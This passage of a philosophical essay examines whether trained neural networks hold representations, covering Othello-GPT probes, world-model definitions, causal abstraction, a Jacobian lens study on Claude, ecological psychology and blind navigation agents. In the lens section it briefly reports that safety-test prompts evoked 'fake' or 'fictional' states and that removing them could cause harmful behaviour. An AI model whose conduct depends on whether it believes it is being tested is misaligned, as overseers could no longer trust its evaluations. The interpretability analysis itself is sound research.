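*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) requires more than statistics. The system's operations must also be sensitive to what a state is about, not just to its position among other states. Taken literally, this seems too demanding, because later layers respond only to activations, just as an arm responds only to neural spikes. It is more useful to read the requirement as saying only that the operations must suit what the state is about.

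### The Othello networks

Othello became the standard test case because the right internal state is known exactly. Two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board, and a new disc flips any line of the opponent's discs that it traps. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly give the discs' colours, but one needs them to work out which moves are legal.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of Othello moves. They gave it neither the board nor the rules. After training on 20 million randomly generated games, its top-ranked move was illegal about 0.01 per cent of the time. It did nearly as well on games that began with an opening they had removed from the training data, so it hadn't just memorised games.

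They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Probes with a hidden layer misclassified only 1.7 per cent of squares at the best layer, compared with roughly 25 per cent for an untrained network. Linear probes had an error rate above 20 per cent.

To test whether the network used this information, the researchers changed its activations until the probe's output showed a board with one disc changed. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the new board. There were 2.68 errors on average without the intervention and 0.12 with it. The method worked about as well for boards that no legal game could produce, which the network can't have seen in training. This is good evidence that its predictions depend on something like a board state.

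The failure of the linear probes had a simple explanation, which Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg gave in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). The network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, not whether it is black or white. Let m be 1 for the mover's disc and −1 for the opponent's, and let t be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when m and t are equal:

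| m | t | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | black |
| 1 | −1 | white |
| −1 | 1 | white |
| −1 | −1 | black |

No weighted sum of m and t, with any threshold, classifies all four rows correctly. Linear probes were more than 99 per cent accurate with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", and adding a vector to the activations made the network treat a square as holding the other player's disc.

The choice of decoder also affects what counts as an error. Baker and colleagues suggest that if only linear decoding counts as usable, the mistakes of the best linear decoder may count as misrepresentations by the network. By that standard, Othello-GPT often misrepresents which discs are black. But it chooses legal moves almost perfectly, so it seems better to say that the experimenters looked for the wrong property.

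*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) concludes from the interventions that the board state "causally determines" the network's outputs. That is probably too strong, because the board state affects the outputs but doesn't fully determine them. Nanda and his co-authors found hints that the network has several ways of predicting legal moves late in the game, when it may be enough to know which squares are empty. Later reviewers say the network also relies on various brittle heuristics.

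Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the Othello experiment with seven language models, including Mistral and LLaMA-2. They reported up to 99 per cent accuracy in matching the models' internal states to the board without labelled examples, and found that the models had learned similar board features. The original result is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to one architecture. But similarity between models is evidence about what information they contain and in what format, so it adds little evidence about whether they use that information.

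*MetaOthello* (2026) trains networks on games with conflicting rules, so that the same moves lead to different boards. A network state that would be right about the board in one game could be wrong in another. Researchers can therefore distinguish tracking the board from tracking the list of moves, which largely coincide in the original game.

### What counts as a world model

By 2025 researchers were using "world model" for many different things. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, gave a definition based on probing. Their illustration is a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera. The world is the living room, and the model is the robot's position on a floor plan. The network contains this model if a simple function, such as a weighted sum, recovers the position from its activations. In symbols, there must be simple functions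 φ and g such that

φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))),

where w is the state of the world, α turns it into camera input, f₁ is the first part of the network's processing, and φ gives the correct position on the plan. In practice the equation need only hold approximately.

This condition alone is too easy to meet, so they add three others. The model is *learned* if no comparably simple function could recover it directly from the input. It is *emergent* if no such function could recover it from the output. It is *causal* if its state predicts some varying aspect of what the network does, which researchers can test by intervening. The h₁ unit in the toy network is causal but not emergent, because the correct output is x. If the input listed x and y, h₁ wouldn't be learned either.

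The first of these conditions matters in practice. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that linear probes could read the locations of places from language models' activations. But statistics about which words occur together already contain a rough linear map of the world, so Li and colleagues say more work is needed to show that the models learned such a map. They give a better example, the "sentiment neuron", a unit that researchers at OpenAI found in 2017 in a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. Its activation indicated whether a review was favourable, and fixing it at a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable text.

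On this definition, even perfect performance doesn't prove that a network has a world model, because the network might rely on a lookup table, like one of the agents that bet on the sticky door. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested how inaccurate a network's world model can be when its predictions are good. They trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The models nearly always gave legal next turns, but the street map implied by their answers contained streets that don't exist and connections that would have to pass over other roads. When the researchers forced occasional detours on one model, its share of valid routes fell from nearly all to about two-thirds.

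In 2025 Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, which it did very accurately. They then trained it further, on a small amount of data, to output the forces on the planets. Its answers didn't follow Newton's law of gravitation, and the formula that best fitted them varied with the sample of solar systems. This suggests that it had not learned to use gravity to predict orbits. It might still have had a good model of positions and speeds, which is enough to continue a smooth path. As with the earlier proofs about general agents, success at predicting the next step only weakly constrains what a network represents.

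### Causal abstraction

Probes and interventions test one property at a time, whereas causal abstraction tests a claim about how several internal states work together. It checks whether changes to a network have the same effects as the corresponding changes to a simpler algorithm. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) argue that this correspondence can explain both what it is for a network to carry out an algorithm and how its internal states can have content.

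They use a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm has variables B₁ and B₂ for whether the first and second pairs match, and answers "yes" if B₁ equals B₂.

A small network can do this when each object is coded as 0 or 1. For inputs x₁ to x₄, let the first four hidden units be

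h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁),
h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃).

If the first pair matches, h₁ and h₂ are both 0, and otherwise one of them is 1. The same goes for h₃ and h₄ with the second pair. The next layer computes the absolute difference between h₁ + h₂ and h₃ + h₄. A result of 0 means "yes" and 1 means "no".

To test whether h₃ and h₄ play the role of B₂, a researcher runs the network on the input (1, 1, 1, 1), for which the answer is "yes". She then runs it on (1, 1, 1, 0), where h₃ is 1 and h₄ is 0, and copies these two values into the first run. The output changes to 1, or "no". Changing B₂ to "different" in the algorithm gives the same answer, so this test succeeds. The share of such exchanges in which the network and the algorithm agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

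Atticus Geiger and colleagues had earlier trained networks on a version of this task, and no set of units in those networks corresponded directly to B₁ or B₂. But rotating the activation vectors revealed two variables that corresponded to them, much as one can recover x and y from u and v.

Geiger and colleagues propose that an internal state inherits its content from the role of the variable it matches. If the inputs already stand for faces and the output for an answer, h₃ and h₄ together represent whether the second pair of faces have the same expression. They carry this information, and the network uses it. If they had the values for "same" when the faces differed, the answer would be wrong in the expected way.

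Real networks match the algorithms used to describe them only approximately, which raises the disjunction problem again. Suppose a trained network treats one mismatched pair, a smile and a smirk, as matching. We could say it computes sameness and misrepresents this pair, but an algorithm whose variable means "same, or a smile and a smirk" fits the network perfectly and implies no error. Geiger and colleagues admit that misrepresentation is possible only if we can prefer a less accurate description. They suggest two possible grounds for doing so: the simpler algorithm predicts more, or a larger system treats the odd response as a mistake and tends to correct it. The second resembles the appeals to learning history discussed earlier, so causal abstraction doesn't replace theories of content.

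### Maps that fit any network

The rotation in the previous example is an alignment map, a reversible function that transforms the activations before the researcher makes the exchange. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if this map can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild assumptions any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task.

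The main assumptions are that different inputs never produce the same hidden state, and that for any required output, each layer has some hidden state that would produce it. A complicated enough map can then work like a lookup table. It identifies the input from the hidden state, computes the algorithm's output after the exchange, and selects a hidden state that leads the rest of the network to that output. Because the map itself computes the algorithm, the success of the exchange tells us almost nothing about the network.

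Their experiments show that this can happen in practice. On the task with two pairs, a non-linear map reached over 80 per cent accuracy even on a network with random weights. They also tested language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Their algorithm had one variable, for the order of the names. Non-linear maps achieved perfect accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task at all.

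Geiger and colleagues reply that the required maps are very complex, and stress how hard Sutter and colleagues found them to learn. The maps were hard to learn for one algorithm, which begins by copying the first object and for which accuracy stayed near 50 per cent, but not in the experiment with the names. In a stronger reply, Geiger and colleagues accept that a network may implement countless algorithms in this minimal sense, but deny that all of them explain what it does. A good explanation should also predict how the network will behave on new inputs.

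One way to limit the maps is to allow only linear ones. In the largest language model, the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own success as training progressed, whereas an eight-layer map fitted almost perfectly from the start. It is also reasonable to guess that later layers can easily use what a linear map can read. But some small recurrent networks store the order of symbols in the lengths of vectors, which a linear map can't separate. Sutter and colleagues also note that a linear map sometimes scored higher on the task than the network itself, so it too may learn part of the answer.

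Researchers can also limit the maps by penalizing complexity. They can report the simplest map that works, and run the same search on an untrained network as a control. In the largest model, only more complex maps fitted perfectly early in training, but maps with one or two layers eventually did. This change during training is better evidence about the network than any single score.

The most useful limit on these maps is probably to require that they generalise. When Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on sentences with names that had not appeared in the maps' training data, accuracy was low. A map that had found how the model tracks the order of names should work for any names. Jing Huang and colleagues reported in 2025 that variables found with linear maps help to predict whether a model will succeed on altered versions of a task, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira. Researchers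 can test generalisation without assuming that the code is linear, and maps that perform the computation themselves do worse on such tests.

### Words that a model is ready to say

Researchers can also fix the map in advance instead of fitting it to a hypothesis. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). Their "Jacobian lens" needs no labelled examples. For each word in a model's vocabulary, it finds the direction in activation space that most tends to make the model output that word, either immediately or later.

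To do this, they calculate how a small change to the activations at one layer would affect the final layer, at the same position in the text and at later ones. They average these effects over a thousand texts and convert the result into scores for words. Averaging removes effects that are peculiar to one context, but it could also miss a state that the model uses heavily in different ways in different contexts. For example, suppose activity along direction A raises the score of "spider" by 3 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 3 in the others, while activity along direction B always raises it by 1. The averages are 0 and 1, so the lens connects "spider" with B alone.

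When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens listed "halfway" and "done" at suitable points, though neither word occurred in the prompt or the answer. In other texts, it detected a bug in code and the function of a protein. When the researchers suppressed the states that the lens identifies, the model still wrote fluently and understood its input, but had trouble with more complex reasoning. In some safety tests the lens listed "fake" or "fictional", and removing those states could cause harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown.

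The researchers compare these states to a global workspace, a limited store whose contents are available to many processes in the brain at once, and take no position on whether the model has experiences. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, comment on the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* Their commentary is not an independent test of the study's results, because they wrote it while the study was still changing, partly in response to their questions.

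The lens's inventors acknowledge its limits. It covers only concepts that correspond to single items in the vocabulary, and its results are mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers. There are also more word directions than dimensions, so combinations of them could reproduce any activation vector. The researchers therefore count only combinations of a few directions with positive weights, and the number they allow is somewhat arbitrary. Without such a restriction, the claim that a state belongs to the workspace would be trivial, as an alignment is when there is no limit on the map.

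Unlike a probe, which starts from what a state correlates with, the lens starts from what the state tends to cause. To find out whether the "halfway" state represents being halfway through a count, one would have to check that it occurs at three when the model counts to five and at five when it counts to ten. One could then add the state too early and see whether the model behaves as if it had less left to count. Similarly, if the "fake" state appeared during a real emergency and led the model to treat the emergency as an exercise, there would be a good case that the model had misrepresented its situation.

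## Ecological readings of trained networks, 1990 to 2026

Researchers who probe a trained network usually expect to find representations in it. Followers of Gibson have suggested that training instead makes a network sensitive to structure in its input, much as experience makes an animal sensitive to structure in light. The philosopher Gary Hatfield tried to combine the two views in 1990. He argued in *Gibsonian representations and connectionist symbol-processing* that Gibsonians could accept representations in the mechanisms that detect information, provided they were not symbols.

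Many cognitive scientists of the time equated representations with symbols in a language of thought, which Gibsonians rejected. Hatfield preferred the older idea that a representation is whatever stands for something. He combined this idea with functional analysis, which explains an ability by dividing it into simpler tasks. Connectionist networks showed how the parts of a mechanism could carry out such tasks without symbols.

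Tau detection can illustrate this. Suppose one unit's activation is the natural logarithm of an approaching object's visual angle, and another's is the logarithm of that angle's growth rate. A third unit adds them with weights of +1 and −1. If the angle is 0.05 radians and grows by 0.025 radians per second, the first two activations are −3.00 and −3.69. The third is therefore 0.69, the logarithm of 2, which means the object will arrive in 2 seconds. The network has detected tau without symbols or premises about the object's size, but its first two units still seem to stand for the quantities that the third one uses.

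A Gibsonian could accept all this and still call the first two units mere links in a causal chain. *Gibson and Gestalt*, a later paper in the same spirit, holds that one can "usefully" describe the mechanisms of information pickup as containing non-symbolic representations. This is a weaker claim than saying that the mechanisms cannot be explained without such representations.

### Direct fit

Ecological theorists found a different argument in large networks. In *Direct Fit to Nature*, Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) compared training with evolution, which fits organisms to their surroundings without understanding those surroundings. They argued that networks with millions of weights interpolate, handling a new case by relating it to similar ones from training, and don't learn simple rules or representations that people could interpret.

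Textbooks used to warn that a model with too many adjustable parameters will memorise its examples and do badly on new ones. Hasson and colleagues replied that this is a danger when the examples cover only a small part of the range. If the examples cover the range densely, nearly every new case lies between old ones.

A stone falls about 5t² metres in t seconds. Someone who doesn't know this law can record the distance every tenth of a second for three seconds, join the points with straight lines, and estimate the distance at 2.55 seconds to within about a centimetre. But if she extends her last line to six seconds, she gets 133.5 metres instead of 180. The network that predicted planets' paths without learning Newton's law may have worked in a similar way.

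Direct fit probably describes much of what networks do, but it doesn't rule out representations. Othello-GPT learned from examples by the same kind of brute-force fitting, yet it acquired a fairly simple internal state that matched the board and affected its moves.

### Loans of intelligence

Davies-Barton, Raja and colleagues, in *Debt-free intelligence* (2022), made direct fit part of a broader argument against the idea that brains send coded messages. They start from Dennett's remark that anyone who calls something in the brain a signal or a message takes out a "loan of intelligence". A message needs a reader, and the theorist must still explain how that reader understands it.

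Neuroscientists often borrow Claude Shannon's theory of communication, which defines the information in a message as log₂(1/P), where P is the message's probability. Suppose a weather station sends "sun" half the time, "cloud" a quarter of the time, and "rain" and "snow" an eighth of the time each. These messages carry 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, or 1.75 bits on average. Calculating this average requires a list of the possible messages and their probabilities. To understand a message, the receiver also needs the code, since a dot means "E" only to someone who knows Morse.

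Davies-Barton and colleagues find four loans in theories that treat perception as decoding. Imagine a round patch that is bright at the top and dark at the bottom. It could be a bump with the light above it or a hollow with the light below. To decode the patch, they argue, a brain would already have to know:

1. what the possibilities are, such as bumps and hollows;
2. how likely each one is;
3. which patterns of light correspond to which possibilities;
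4. the code that produces those patterns, including physical facts such as that light usually comes from above.

Gibson's defenders argued in 1981 that if an animal needs knowledge in order to perceive, it can't get that knowledge by perceiving. The psychologist Randy Gallistel answers that natural selection supplied this knowledge, but Davies-Barton and colleagues doubt that it did.

The argument seems too hasty about the first two loans. Shannon's formula requires probabilities, but nothing in the brain has to believe them. Beer and Williams calculated how much information their simulated agent's neurons carried about an object's size without assuming that the agent knew the range of sizes. The argument is stronger against theories in which the brain literally infers what is in front of it.

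Autoencoders are a possible counterexample because they seem to learn their own code. An autoencoder learns to reproduce its input at its output, usually through a hidden layer with fewer units than either. The encoder compresses the input, and the decoder reconstructs it. Training reduces the difference between input and output, so nobody has to supply labels.

Davies-Barton and colleagues looked for hidden ways in which networks rely on their designers' knowledge, and found several possible examples. Designers may assume that similar inputs should have similar codes, that a few independent causes explain the data, or that the important causes change slowly. Some autoencoders also start with assumptions about how probable different combinations of causes and inputs are. The designers know these things, but Davies-Barton and colleagues doubt that the network does, because it never uses them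 as beliefs. The assumptions describe conditions under which the network works well.

An example from the psychologist William Warren illustrates the same point in animals. The larva of a water beetle hunts prey that floats on the surface of a pond. It can find the surface by swimming towards the light. This works because light comes from above, but the larva needn't believe that light comes from above.

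Davies-Barton and colleagues conclude that an autoencoder's weights adjust to structure that is really present in the input, as animals become attuned to ecological information. In their view, an autoencoder isn't a communication system and doesn't need a code. They admit that much more work is needed to show that this is the better account of brains or networks.

The beetle larva example also helps coding theorists. If an animal's wiring can exploit the direction of light without a belief about it, they can say that brains tell bumps from hollows in the same way. That removes most of what they still had to explain, along with much of the reason to prefer attunement to a code.

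### Two readings that are always equal

A very small autoencoder shows how hard it is to choose between the two descriptions. Two light meters stand side by side under a lamp, so their readings, x₁ and x₂, are always equal. The autoencoder has one hidden unit,

h = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂,

and two outputs, both equal to h. After training, someone shades the second meter.

| Readings | Hidden unit | Output |
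|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) |
| (2, 2) | 2 | (2, 2) |
| (2, 0) | 1 | (1, 1) |

Training on equal readings isn't enough to produce these weights. A network with h = x₁ would reproduce all the training examples just as well, but it would turn (2, 0) into (2, 2). Designers often add a small penalty for large weights, which favours an equal split because 0.5² + 0.5² is less than 1² + 0². The designer's assumption hardly matters during training here, but it determines what the network does when conditions change.

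A defender of representation can say that h stands for the lamp's brightness. When the second meter is in the shade, the lamp is still at 2 but h is 1, so h misrepresents the brightness. An ecological theorist can say that the network has become attuned to light in a place where the two readings always agree, and that it fails outside this niche without anything in it being false. Kalmijn's shark, which dug for food at a pair of electrodes, can also be described in either way.

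No measurement of this network seems to separate the two verdicts. Under both, an observer can read the lamp's brightness from h while the meters agree, and setting h to 2 will produce (2, 2). The average reading always equaled the lamp's brightness in training, so the ecological theorist has a disjunction problem too. When the readings are 2 and 0, h is their average. If h represents the average, it is correct, and if the network is attuned to the average, its attunement hasn't failed.

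The idea of error could be more useful in a larger system. Suppose such a system had a part that compared the output, (1, 1), with the input, (2, 0), and stopped the system from relying on h when they differed. An experimenter could check this by giving that part a false difference and seeing whether the system ignored a good value of h. The system would then meet Gładziejewski's requirement that it detect its own errors. An ecological theorist could reply that the system had become attuned to the difference as well, but the two sides would then disagree about little except the word "error". In an ordinary autoencoder, only the training program uses the difference between output and input.

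### Looking for tau in a black box

Faries and Raja, in *Black Boxes and Theory Deserts*, use the ecological approach to address the practical complaint that networks with millions of parameters are impossible to understand. They limit their claim to networks that serve as models of cognition. They argue that these networks seem opaque because researchers keep asking which units perform which steps of a computation and what the units represent. They recommend starting with the input instead. For a network that has to judge time to contact, this means preparing data that contain tau and ignoring variations in colour and shape.

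Preparing the data carefully is good advice, but it doesn't ensure that the network uses tau. Suppose every ball in the training films is 0.2 m wide and approaches at 10 m/s. The network can then compute the time to contact from the angle θ alone, as 0.02/θ. A ball twice as wide at a distance of 10 m takes up 0.04 radians, so the network would estimate 0.5 seconds instead of the correct 1 second. Faries and Raja say that a network that models a cognitive system must be detecting the ecological variable, because their theory says that cognitive systems do. This seems to assume what researchers have to find out, which is the variable the network uses. Size also influences people's judgements.

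Faries and Raja also predict that the overall activity of a suitable network will be "tau-coupled" to an approaching object, which researchers could test. The tau of a quantity that is falling to zero is its present value divided by the rate at which it is falling, and two such quantities are tau-coupled if their taus keep the same ratio. For example, if a network's total activity fell in proportion to the square of an object's distance, its tau would always be half the object's. An object 20 m away and approaching at 10 m/s would have a tau of 2 seconds, and the activity would have a tau of 1 second. Some studies have looked for this relation between approaching objects and brain activity.

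But an experimenter who found this could also decode the object's distance from the activity, and many neuroscientists would say that the network represented the approach. The prediction is worth testing to learn what the network tracks, but the result couldn't show that tracking isn't representation. Faries and Raja concede that they don't yet know how a network would detect tau. To find out, researchers would probably have to examine the network's units, and the Othello experiments suggest that researchers can sometimes say what such units represent.

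### Networks that do not look around

Gibson might have objected to calling any of these networks attuned, because they don't explore. An autoencoder receives pictures that people have chosen, and it can't move around an object to see the back.

Davies-Barton and colleagues recognise part of this problem. A network could detect an invariant like tau only in data that change over time, such as films. But a film doesn't change when its viewer moves. The researchers also don't know whether, as an object approached, a network would interpolate between values of tau, between suitable actions, or both. Language models are even further from Gibson's case, because words are connected to things mostly by convention, not by physical law.

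Hidden layers also look like what Gibson denied, since researchers can read a property from a layer, alter it there and change the output accordingly. Davies-Barton and colleagues answer that perception has many causes inside the body, and that Gibson denied only that any of them is a message from which the animal must work out what is there. Their answer is consistent, but a hidden layer that is only a cause in their sense can still pass Harding's tests for information and use, so Gibsonians who give this answer are rejecting less than they seem to.

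Sabrina Golonka and Andrew Wilson, two ecological psychologists, came close to accepting that conclusion in 2019. They observed that representations are useful to a theory because they let an animal organise its behaviour around things distant in space or time. Ecological information already does this, since the expanding image of a ball can stand in for the ball's approach, and the neural activity that the information causes can do it too. Both are representations on some definitions, and Golonka and Wilson called them "ecological representations". In their view, the neural activity gets its meaning from the lawful connection between the information and the surroundings, so it needs no code.

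Golonka and Wilson's account resembles Hatfield's compromise, although it gives light a larger role. It seems most convincing while the information is still arriving. They also wanted to explain behaviour towards absent things, but a law connecting light with surroundings helps less when there is no light to detect.

### Finding the way without sight

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained simulated agents that couldn't see to reach a goal in digital copies of real houses. At each step, an agent received the goal's position and its own position and heading relative to where it had started. It could go forward 25 cm, turn 10 degrees or stop. It learned from rewards for approaching and reaching the goal. Its memory was an LSTM, a general-purpose recurrent network with no part designed to hold a map.

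In 18 unfamiliar houses, the agent stopped within 20 cm of the goal on 95 per cent of trials. Its efficiency score was 63 per cent, about what it would get by always walking 16 metres when 10 would do. A simple rule, "head for the goal and follow any wall you meet", scored 46 per cent even when it was given the correct way to turn at each wall. Agents without memory almost always failed, and performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps, or 89 metres of travel.

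The agents had no sense of touch, but in a simulation without noise, an unusually short step forward is a reliable sign of an obstacle. A linear probe on the 3,072 values in an agent's memory detected with 98 per cent accuracy whether the agent's last action had caused a collision. An ecological psychologist could reasonably call this attunement to information about walls.

The researchers also copied the final memory of an agent that had reached the goal into a second agent at the starting point. The second agent had learned to use such memories in other houses but had never been in this one. It scored 85 per cent for efficiency, about 13 points more than agents that began with an empty memory or with one that an untrained network had formed along the same route. It did equally well when it had to go from the goal back to the start.

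The second agent saved distance mostly by leaving out detours. It also crossed a small amount of floor that the first had never covered. In houses where the first agent had taken an inefficient route, the second was on average 32 cm from the nearest point on that route, not much more than one step.

Wijmans and colleagues then trained another network to draw a floor plan from the memory. They scored each drawing by dividing the area that was open floor on both the drawing and the true plan by the area that was open on either. The score averaged 32.5 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for the memory of an untrained agent. The plans were rough, and some of their accuracy came from what the drawing network had learned about houses in general, such as that corridors have parallel walls.

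The transplant is better evidence of an internal stand-in than the floor plans are. The second agent hadn't explored the house, so its past coupling with the house can't explain why it avoided the detours. In another version of the test, the researchers also turned off its position signal, and it still often completed trips of up to 5 metres. The transplanted state could therefore guide movement around walls that the agent had never encountered and could not sense.

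But the second agent had to learn to use such memories, much as a probe does. The transplant shows that the memory contains usable information about the layout, but not that the first agent used it as a map. Wijmans and colleagues call any spatial representation a map if it supports behaviour such as taking shortcuts, and they don't claim to know how the network stores it.

Some of their other results fit the ecological view better. The memory retained less about detours than about the rest of the route, so it wasn't an inner copy of everything the agent had encountered. Agents trained in a single house with fixed coordinates learned its shortest routes but failed completely in other houses, as one would expect if they were attuned to a narrow niche. The memories of agents with a depth camera produced slightly worse floor plans than those of untrained agents when measured by overlap (40.1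 against 42.9 per cent), but better ones by another measure. Perhaps an agent that can see a room has less need to remember it, as Brooks would have expected.

In 2025 Thomas Bush and colleagues intervened more precisely on an agent that had learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Using linear probes, they could predict from the agent's activations where it would later move and push the boxes, and changing those activations led it to carry out a different plan. The agent could see the whole board, but it couldn't sense moves it hadn't made yet. An ecological theorist could say that the board affords many sequences of moves, but would still have to mention the agent's internal state to explain why it chose one sequence and switched to another after the intervention.
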